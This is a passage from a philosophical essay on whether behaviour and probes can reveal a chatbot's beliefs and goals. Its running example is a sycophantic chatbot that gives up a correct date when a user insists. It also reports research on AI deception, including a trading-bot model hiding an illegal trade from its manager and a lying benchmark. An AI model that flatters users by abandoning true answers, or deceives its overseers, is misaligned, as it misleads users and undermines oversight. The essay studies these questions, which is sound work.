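In the bridge example, suppose that before the user objects, the chatbot is 90 per cent confident in 1932 and 10 per cent confident in 1934. Here are two ways to fill in the rest, with invented numbers.

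| | Wants to please | Wants to tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 1932, which a user with no opinion will probably accept | 1932, the likelier date |
| How it treats the user's insistence | As no evidence about the date | As 20 times likelier if the date is 1934 than if it is 1932 |
| Belief afterwards | 90% confident in 1932 | 69% confident in 1934 |
| Second reply | Accepts 1934 | Accepts 1934 |

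The 69 per cent comes from Bayes's rule. The odds of 1934 against 1932 start at 0.1 to 0.9. Multiplying them by 20 gives 2 to 0.9, so the probability of 1934 is 2/2.9, or about 0.69. More trust in the user has exactly the same effect on the replies as a stronger wish to please.

The interpreter could test the chatbot with a user who says, "I'm only guessing, but I insist on 1934." A guess is hardly evidence, so a truth-telling chatbot should keep to 1932, while one that wants to please should switch to 1934. If the chatbot switches, she has some reason to think that it wants to please. But this assumes that it believes the user is guessing. A very trusting truth-telling chatbot could take the remark for modesty and switch because it thinks the user is right.

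More tests would help, because an interpreter could keep the truth-telling reading only by attributing stranger and stranger beliefs to the chatbot. But they help only if the interpreter can judge which beliefs would be strange for a chatbot to have. Williams's account of interpretation required the same judgment about good reasons.

As with Lewis's method, the interpreter has more evidence if the chatbot also carries out tasks, because its actions might contradict what it says. But Smith and colleagues warn that apparent deception in real use has many possible explanations and may be even harder to label than a constructed example.

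### Role-play and sensitivity to wording

Smith and colleagues also examined MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The prompt mentions a security incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was. It also described its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although Gemini may only have been playing a character.

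To test how realistic such scenarios seem to models, the researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect each prompt in ordinary use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because the question itself might have lowered the ratings, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the sender of each prompt was likely to have. For MASK prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

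In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After a MASK prompt, this request almost always made the model identify itself as Gemini again, but after "You are Qwen" it usually did not. The model also returned to identifying as Gemini more often after "Pretend you are Qwen" than after "You are Qwen", so Smith and colleagues doubt that it was only obeying its instructions. They think the plain statement changed what it believed about itself.

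The different results could also arise without any change of belief, if the model follows instructions literally. "Pretend you are Qwen" gives it a role to drop when someone tells it to stop role-playing, but "You are Qwen" doesn't.

An interpreter could try the same request on the bridge chatbot. If it went back to saying 1932, that would fit the performance reading, but it would also fit a chatbot that had conceded the point or taken the request as a hint that the user now wanted a different answer. Smith and colleagues also question whether a model that drops a role when asked was aware of playing one beforehand.

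Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A system whose behaviour shifts with every rephrasing doesn't seem to be pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies:

- Each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, an answer of 1932 tomorrow is not good evidence of what today's agent believed.
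- A stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different answers. If so, the variation shows that the model often says what it does not believe.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose between these. They find some evidence of settled dispositions in games, where GPT-4 asked for a smaller share of the money as the responder after playing the proposer. They find more evidence in agents that plan and debug software over many steps. But users set those agents' goals, many agents start each session without memory, and several layers of training and instruction push their behaviour in different directions.

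The chatbot may also have no belief about the bridge. Lederman and Mahowald allow for some inconsistency, since people contradict themselves too. But if a model gave wildly different answers to every question about Lu, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would no longer help predict its behaviour, and an interpretivist would stop attributing them.

DeVita thinks interpretivism attributes mental states far too readily. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants a clean floor, but he denies that this describes anything real. He would describe models by their stored information and the certainty attached to each output, without psychological words. Chalmers has suggested speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which need only make sense of behaviour. These terms avoid suggesting that a chatbot has a human mind, but in the bridge example we would still want to know whether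 the chatbot's certainty, or its quasi-belief, favoured 1932 or 1934 when it gave in.

### What internal evidence adds

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a list of what a typical person would do in every possible situation, so the body behaves normally. Peacocke denied that it has any beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable but points out that an interpretivist can agree with Peacocke by telling the ideal interpreter about the list. Facts about a system's internal workings can therefore matter even on a view that starts from behaviour.

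Internal states matter more to representationalists, who hold that a believer must have an internal state that represents what it believes and affects its behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein think questions about a model's beliefs are easier to answer on this view, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside the model.

Such an examination revealed how a small network had learned modular addition, which is addition as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but most new sums wrong. Much later in training, it got the new sums right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked inside and found that it had learned to place numbers around a circle and add by moving along it. The early and late versions gave the same answers to every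 training sum but produced them in different ways.

For attitudes, the most ambitious proposal is the one Chalmers calls propositional interpretability. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger", which would list a system's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence as it runs. For the bridge, an ideal log might read:

- Judgment (confidence 0.9): the bridge opened in 1932.
- Goal: the user is satisfied.
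- Action: say that the bridge opened in 1934.

A log like this would support the concession reading, but no current method can produce one. Several methods can show that a concept is active in a model, but this is much less informative, because the concept of 1932 might be active whether the chatbot believes that date is correct or is about to reject it.

### How a probe works

The commonest tool for finding belief-like states is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one that detects whether the model treats a statement as true, they would:

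1. Collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at a chosen point, as a list of numbers *h*.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w* · *h* + *b* is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Test the probe on statements that they did not use in training.

The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) turns the score into a probability. For example, if *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

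Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model from 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

This alone doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board. The activations might contain only the moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from them. The researchers therefore changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different piece on a square. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using the information the probe had found.

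Chalmers describes two sources of content. A state may represent something because it carries information about that thing, or because of how the system uses the state. Researchers test for information with probes and for use by altering the activations.

Other studies have extended this work to ordinary language models. Probes have recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, which suggests that a model could well encode when a bridge opened. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers and found that the same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. When the model wrote verse, features for possible rhymes became active before it began the line.

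Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world. They are less sure that models have beliefs, which may also require some internal distinction between what the model accepts as true and what it merely represents. Some researchers claim to have found this distinction with probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that those studies are flawed.

### Who labels the examples?

A probe can be no more reliable than the labels that researchers use to train and test it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using simple examples that instructed the model to be honest or dishonest. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies in several more realistic tests. In one of these, the model makes an illegal trade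 on a tip and hides this from its manager.

Smith and colleagues do not dispute that such probes detect something, but they question the labels. The prompt for the trading test gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. The model might therefore be deceiving someone, or writing the part of a deceiver for a user it does not expect to fool. Researchers who call its reply deceptive have already chosen the first reading. A probe that matches their labels almost perfectly might detect either deception or the portrayal of it.

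A truth probe would have a similar problem in the bridge case. Suppose it marks "The bridge opened in 1932" as true just as the chatbot accepts 1934. This would be good evidence that the chatbot still had the right date available and had not completely changed its mind. But the researchers trained the probe on statements they knew to be true, so it might have learned to detect what the chatbot believes, what reference books contain or what most people would say. On easy questions, these are usually the same.

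They could separate these possibilities by testing statements that are false but widely repeated, or by altering the state and checking whether the chatbot's other answers change as they would if the state were a belief. If the chatbot then gave the wrong age for the bridge and put the wrong date on a plaque, the state would look much more like a belief. Chalmers adds that probes have so far worked for belief-like states and do not obviously extend to goals. The log might therefore omit the goal of satisfying the user even if it included the date.

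### When a mechanism goes wrong

Kripke objected to looking for norms in a mechanism at all. Suppose someone says she means addition because a machine inside her adds. Real machines can break, so a wire might melt and the machine might answer 5 to 68 + 57. We would call this a malfunction because we think the machine was supposed to add, but its physical workings also fit the description that it perfectly computes a different function, whose value here is 5. We therefore need a standard for the machine before we can call any of its answers a malfunction, just as we needed one for the speaker.

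At the lowest level, a language model has a clear standard of correctness, the arithmetic its engineers specified. A faulty chip that multiplies two numbers wrongly violates that standard. But the chatbot can accept 1934 while every multiplication is correct, so we can't use this standard to decide whether its reply was a mistake.

The difficulty also arises for any state that a probe finds. Suppose a pattern of activations occurs with 98 per cent of true dates, and also with a few false dates that many websites repeat. We could say that the pattern represents a date as true and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents a date as widely repeated and is always right. Chalmers mentions a condition proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy which cases are misrepresentations,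 because both descriptions fit the same activations.

The best reply is that a mechanism's history can supply the standard. A heart that stops is malfunctioning because hearts exist to pump blood. Teleosemantic theories similarly hold that what a state represents depends on what natural selection favoured it for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to provide a standard of normal function. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, so the standard comes from neither the model's present behaviour nor the interpreter's preferences.

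This answers Kripke's claim that a mechanism has no standard of its own, provided that the mechanism's history counts as part of it. But history may not determine which of the relevant descriptions of a state's function is right. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and it evolved because it helped them catch flies. When a toad snaps at a pellet, the state is in error if its function is to detect flies, but correct if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

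Training raises the same problem for the chatbot. A model that learns to predict text does well by tracking what people write about a bridge, including the errors they copy from one another. Later training favours answers that satisfy raters, who may not check the date. The pattern's function might therefore be to track the truth, common opinion or what raters will accept.

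## Attributing goals to a system of unknown rationality

If a chatbot gives up a correct date whenever a user insists it is wrong, we might conclude that the chatbot wants to agree with people, or that it wants to tell the truth but is bad at standing its ground. The first explanation attributes the behaviour to the chatbot's goal, and the second to how it pursues its goal. Computer scientists formalised this problem because they hoped to build machines that could learn what people want by watching them. Their examples are therefore mostly human, but the mathematics applies to any system.

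In the formal version, a policy specifies what a system does in every situation. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the system wants more. This function can differ from the rewards developers give in training. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including any bias, forgetfulness or confusion.

### When the observer knows the planner

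Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from a policy. The observer needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, which she then applies in reverse. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the most common models are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. Optimality assumes that the system always does what is best by its own reward, while the other two allow for some random noise.

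Suppose we know that the chatbot always gives the reply with the highest reward, and we are considering two reward functions. One gives 1 for the true date and 0 for any other. The other gives 1 for a date the user will accept and 0 for any other. If a user merely asks when the bridge opened, the chatbot should answer 1932 under both functions. If the user insists on 1934, it should keep to 1932 under the first and accept 1934 under the second, so this one new situation is enough to tell the functions apart.

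Some ambiguity remains however many tests we run. If we double every reward, or add 10 to each, the best reply is still the best. But this is harmless, because the chatbot's order of preferences stays the same.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the conditions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a system's goal. The system must see its whole environment, maximise its reward perfectly and keep the same goal in new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

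The method can go badly wrong if the observer has the wrong model of the planner. Suppose she assumes the chatbot is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>reward</sup>, and she sees it accept the user's date in 80 per cent of disputes. The odds of accepting are 4 to 1, so she infers that accepting has a higher reward than refusing, by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the chatbot was aiming for the truth but had a systematic tendency to give in to confident users, she has mistaken that tendency for a goal, and more disputes like these would make her more confident in the mistake.

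*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) determines exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. An observer can use these limits to judge how much error in her model she can tolerate, but she must already know something about the planner to know how much error there is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving the model either by adding details of human reasoning by hand or by trying to learn the planner from data. An observer who could learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone would not need to assume anything about either.

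### When the planner is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone if she doesn't know how rational it is. To isolate the problem, they assume that she already knows the system's whole policy, and therefore all its dispositions, and can predict every action. The system has a fixed set of actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner *p* maps a reward function *R* to a policy, and the pair fits the system's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

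The bridge example needs only two actions, saying 1932 and saying 1934, and two situations. The chatbot's policy is to say 1932 when the user asks and 1934 when the user insists on 1934. The four pairs below fit this policy. Each cell gives the reward for saying 1932, then the reward for saying 1934.

| Planner | Rewards when the user asks | Rewards when the user insists | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
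| Rational: gives the reply with the highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1932, then 1934 |
| Anti-rational: gives the reply with the lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 1932, then 1934 |
| Indifferent: gives these replies whatever the rewards are | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1932, then 1934 |
| Yielding: gives the reply with the highest reward, unless the user insists on another | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1932, then 1934 |

The rational chatbot wants to do exactly what it does. The anti-rational chatbot wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. The indifferent chatbot wants nothing. The yielding chatbot wants to give the true date but fails under pressure, which is how most people would describe a sycophantic assistant.

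Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the table. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose the indifferent planner, which produces the policy from any reward function. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the policy does so from some reward function. So the policy rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after a family of theorems showing that no method of learning or searching works without assumptions about the problem.

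Testing the chatbot in new environments no longer helps when its rationality is unknown. Suppose the observer tells the chatbot that a safety inspection depends on the date, and it now keeps to 1932. It may want the truth and yield only when little is at stake, or it may want agreement and have misjudged what would please this user. If she knew that the chatbot was rational, its refusal would count against a simple wish to agree. Without that knowledge, she can keep any reward function by changing the planner she assumes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, she has already seen what the chatbot does in every situation, so she has no further test to run.

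A wrong guess about the reward can do harm if someone acts on it. Suppose a helper must choose a reply on the system's behalf. Its regret is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which states that for any policy the helper might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible.

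With two replies and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, when the helper picks a reply worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A helper that always picks the same reply risks this. One that tosses a coin has an expected reward of 0 when it could have had 1, so its expected regret is 1, and no policy can guarantee less. But these are worst cases over every possible reward function, including many implausible ones. An observer could try to exclude those by preferring simpler explanations.

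### Simplicity as a guide to goals

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing in a given programming language. They show that three strange pairs, which they call degenerate, are almost as simple as any pair that fits. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces the policy from them.
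2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into each degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the instruction is to follow the policy and set every reward to 0. For the rational planner, it is to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both parts of this second pair gives the anti-rational one.
3. So each degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by no more than a small constant, the length of these instructions.

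They also show that every pair has an opposite of about the same length. We construct it by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner read each reward with its sign reversed. The two reversals cancel, as they did in Massey's translation manual, so the policy stays the same. Simplicity therefore does little to help us decide between a system that pursues its goals fairly well and one that has the opposite goals and pursues them backwards.

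The constant determines how little the pairs differ in length. Lengths are usually turned into probabilities by halving the probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. Writing the two reversals probably takes a few bits in most languages, which would count somewhat against the backwards system. But these lengths depend on the language, as they did when we compressed the record of disputes. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, and there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable.

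They also conjecture that the pairs we would accept as sensible accounts of a person are much more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons. First, a sensible account has to specify how strong every bias is. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, it depends on judgments that vary. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently in one study, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about gambles. Third, people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

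These are good reasons to think that a sensible account of a person is complex, but the conjecture needs it to be more complex than her behaviour, which is complex too. The shortest program that produces her behaviour might work by calculating what she wants and then applying her biases. If so, every short description of her policy would contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't exclude this. Whether this is true of a chatbot depends on whether anything like a goal helps produce its replies, which is a question about its internal workings.

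Where the conjecture holds, the simplest account will be that the system wants to do exactly what it does, or that it wants nothing. Neither account leaves room for mistakes, so an interpreter who relied on simplicity would describe the sycophantic chatbot as a perfect success.

Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. If we count running time as well as length, the rational planner with made-up rewards is slow, because it has to run the policy once for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner is as fast as the policy itself, and the rational one can be nearly as fast if it is allowed to read the program that computes its rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures that are indifferent in some situations and have made-up rewards in the others.

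### What is a normative assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, by which they mean assumptions about the reward function, the planner or both that "cannot be deduced from observations". These concern which rewards are more likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the definition to assumptions about beliefs and biases. His examples include:

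- People are at least weakly rational.
- The anchoring effect, as seen in a given case, is a bias.
- People often don't think of courses of action that they have never seen before.

The claim that people overlook unfamiliar options is a hypothesis about how they think. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Calling this effect a bias adds the judgement that people who pay more after thinking of a high number are making a mistake, whereas people who pay more for nicer chocolate are not. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, so the difference is not obvious from the pattern of choices.

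A normative assumption can therefore contain both a hypothesis and a norm. "Giving in to insistent users is a weakness of this chatbot" contains the hypothesis that accepting 1934 does not serve the chatbot's goal, which is true or false if there is a fact about what that goal is. The assumption also relies on a norm, which the interpreter supplies, that a system should do what best serves its goals and errs when it does not. Some normative assumptions, such as "this person probably cares about money", are only hypotheses.

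The word "normative" can mislead here, because what someone wants is part of how things are, if there is a fact about it at all. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. But Hume's problem arises at the next stage, when a machine treats a person's wants as what it ought to bring about. Likewise, a chatbot's goal does not determine the standard by which to judge its replies.

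The theorem shows that behaviour underdetermines the reward function, but not that there is no fact about what that function is. Armstrong says the result is not a radical scepticism on which we can't know anything. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and lapses, and he and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Davidson's interpreter relies on charity in much the same way. Agreement shows that people share such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true, and we have less reason to trust them when the subject is a chatbot.

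How many assumptions an observer needs is an open question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for a learning program to make sense of psychology papers and novels, and it could learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so many mechanisms in the brain that a few examples don't separate them. The program would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech. A chatbot's statements about its own goals raise the same difficulty.

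### Could internal evidence replace the assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern what an observer can learn from a policy. Someone could reply that the observer should look inside the system instead, and an example in their appendix supports this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She might want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she might want to charm him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead.

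In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. We could tell them apart if we could read the procedure in Alice's head. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, which would mean she wants money. Or she might estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half, which would mean she is trying to lose because she wants Bob's affection.

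We can tell them apart only if the labels in the procedure are right. If the quantity labelled "chance of winning" tracked her chance of losing, we would have to reverse the diagnosis. A sequel to Armstrong's post, also called *Learning human preferences*, develops this point by distinguishing three kinds of access to a system. An observer with black-box access knows the system's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds knowledge of the algorithm, and structured white-box access adds labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

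According to the post, simplicity is a good guide for inferring a system's internal structure (going from a black box to a white box), but a poor one for labelling the parts of that structure. We could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. We could also create an internal version of the indifferent planner by shrinking both parts to mere channels and calling everything else the action selector. That labelling is simpler because it leaves fewer boundaries to specify.

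The post's remedy is to add requirements, which it calls structural assumptions, to the concepts of belief and preference. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, so a part of the system that changes with every input is unlikely to be a preference. These assumptions partly spell out what we mean by "belief" and "preference", which makes them less arbitrary than they might seem. A researcher could use them to look for beliefs in a chatbot without assuming that it is rational.

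Internal evidence could therefore replace much of the hypothesis in a normative assumption. It might show, for example, that the chatbot retrieves 1932 and that a separate process overrides that answer when the user insists. It is less likely to replace the norm, because the override, like the melted wire in Kripke's machine, counts as a flaw only by some standard. A commenter on the post also asked what happens if preferences are just a useful summary that onlookers compute from the algorithm, rather than part of it.

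### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They first criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), on which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. A mouse that always takes the shortest route through a maze to the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

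Rajcic and Søgaard's first premise is that such scores depend on how we set up the model. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse is behaving optimally. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero to any goal that the system cannot affect. This deals with the missing cheese, but whether a system can affect a goal may also depend on how we describe the situation. Rajcic and Søgaard say that such technical problems would be easy to address, so the premise gives their conclusion little support.

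A more serious premise is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, anything that stops its hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can add a condition to any description of a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far may fit both versions. This is the gerrymandering objection applied to goals, and testing the mouse with cream cheese or in a different maze would not remove it.

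Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the measures break down when agents respond to each other. If one mouse watches another, it has to guess whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be making the same guess about it. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But a quantity can be objective even if nobody can calculate it, just as chess has a best opening move, or several equally good ones, even if nobody finds out which.

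Their last premise is that examining internal states doesn't help. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, and a goal can depend on facts outside the system. A mouse, for example, might seek cheese while representing it only as something yellow. To test whether a network's goal can be read from its weights, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to identify the task from the weights. The probes did no better than chance.

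This result is weak evidence for their view that networks do not encode goals directly. A network's weights determine how it sorts any data, so we could identify its task by running it on samples from each task, unless the same boundary solves both. The information is then in the weights, but the probes failed to extract it. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal in the sense that matters for a mouse.

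Rajcic and Søgaard consider the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful even if goals are elusive in theory. They largely accept this, and ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions. A stronger reply is that a measurement can be relative to something without being subjective. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the track gets the same answer. Likewise, two researchers who agree on a candidate goal, an environment and a model of the agent should calculate the same score. MacDermott and colleagues already define their measure relative to a stated goal.

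This reply preserves the measurement but leaves the researcher to choose the candidate. It also keeps the same assumption about the planner, that a system with a goal pursues it nearly optimally. A chatbot that wants the truth but always gives in will therefore score low on how well "it is optimising for the truth" predicts its replies.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI agents into realistic simulations and watching how patterns such as persistence develop, without first attributing goals to them. We could learn a good deal from this about whether a system is safe to use. But we would still have to decide how to interpret the additional behaviour it produces.

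### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tried to separate a system's goal from its beliefs by studying its behaviour and its internal states together. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a whole grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. The researchers used 10 random grids for each combination of size and density, and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

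The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. The results don't show whether it made bad moves because it held the goal weakly or because it had mistaken beliefs about the grid.

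The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. A small neural network probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39 per cent on 11 × 11 grids. On average, the reconstructed maps put the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but they showed walls poorly. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the reconstructed map.

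| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the reconstructed map | Share of bad moves that were best on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were bad on the real grid made sense on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these bad moves would fit the map by chance, because the model has only four moves and a slightly misplaced goal can easily make a wrong move look right.

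The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did at every size. We would expect the reverse if the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking only the most likely square for the model and for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But with more candidates, more moves count as correct, so part of this improvement comes from looser scoring.

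They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the model reasoned, but even then the decoder got the first five moves right only 7 per cent of the time.

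The causal evidence is much weaker. The researchers altered the activations as if the model or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Altering single layers at the points where they had decoded the map with probes had no effect. So the activations contained information about the grid, but the study does not establish that the model used the particular states they probed to choose its moves.

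The study covers one modest model in a simple world. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked into walls. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, returned to known dead ends. The researchers left these tests for later work because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

The prompt also told the model which square to reach, so the researchers had a candidate goal from the start. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they fixed the reward function, took the best possible route as their standard for the planner, and used the activations to estimate the model's beliefs. This is a sensible way to study a system with instructions, but it is harder to apply to the chatbot in the bridge example, whose goal we are trying to find out.

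The problem arose even in the maze. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its bad moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, the model took the one with the key 67 per cent of the time. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. We could describe this behaviour as a second goal, collecting keys, or as a flaw in how the model pursues its only goal. Locating the key in the model's activations with a probe would not show which description is right, because the model has to represent the key on either one.

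## Scorekeeping accounts of meaning

So far, the interpreter has looked for a norm in what the system does, what it wants or what happens inside it. Brandom looks for norms in how speakers treat one another. People can treat a remark as right or wrong without stating a rule, just as they can wince at a wrong note. He hopes this avoids the dilemma between explicit rules and mere regularities.

Brandom, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, separates two groups of philosophers who explain meaning by use. One group, to which he belongs, wants to explain how people *ought* to use words. Followers of Quine's behaviourism, his example of the other, describe only how people do use them. His own description relies on four ideas:

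- Commitment: a speaker who makes a claim takes on responsibility for it. She has to accept what follows from it, and defend it or withdraw it if someone challenges her.
- Entitlement: a speaker is entitled to a claim if she has the right to make it, for example because she has good evidence or a reliable source.
- Incompatibility: two claims are incompatible if a commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People do contradict themselves, so someone can be committed to both.
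- Material inference: some inferences are good because of what their ordinary words mean, not because of their logical form. An example is "The bridge opened in 1932, so it opened before 1940."

For Brandom, a claim gets its content from how it commits or entitles a speaker to other claims. Anyone who calls a ball red is committed to the claims that it is coloured and takes up space, and is not entitled to call it blue. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he calls talk "deontic scorekeeping" (deontic means concerning duties and permissions). A remark's significance lies in how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to one another and acknowledge as their own.

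### Keeping score on the bridge

The idea of a score comes from Lewis, who compared conversation to baseball in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). In baseball, the score and the rules determine which moves are allowed next. A conversation's score includes what everyone takes for granted, and it adjusts more easily than a baseball score. If someone mentions her sister and nobody objects, the others start to take for granted that she has one. Lewis described one score for the whole conversation, whereas Brandom has each participant keep a separate score on everyone, and nobody has the authority to declare one official.

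Suppose that the user in the bridge example has believed in 1934 all along and insists on it without giving a reason. This is how he might score the chatbot:

| Move | Chatbot's commitment | Is it entitled? | Does the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the date | None | – | – |
| The chatbot says 1932 | 1932 | Yes, it may have a source | No |
| The user insists on 1934 | 1932 | Not until it answers him | No |
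| The chatbot says he is right | 1934 | Yes, on his authority | Yes |

A librarian who has read the newspaper report of the opening is also following the conversation. Her score is different:

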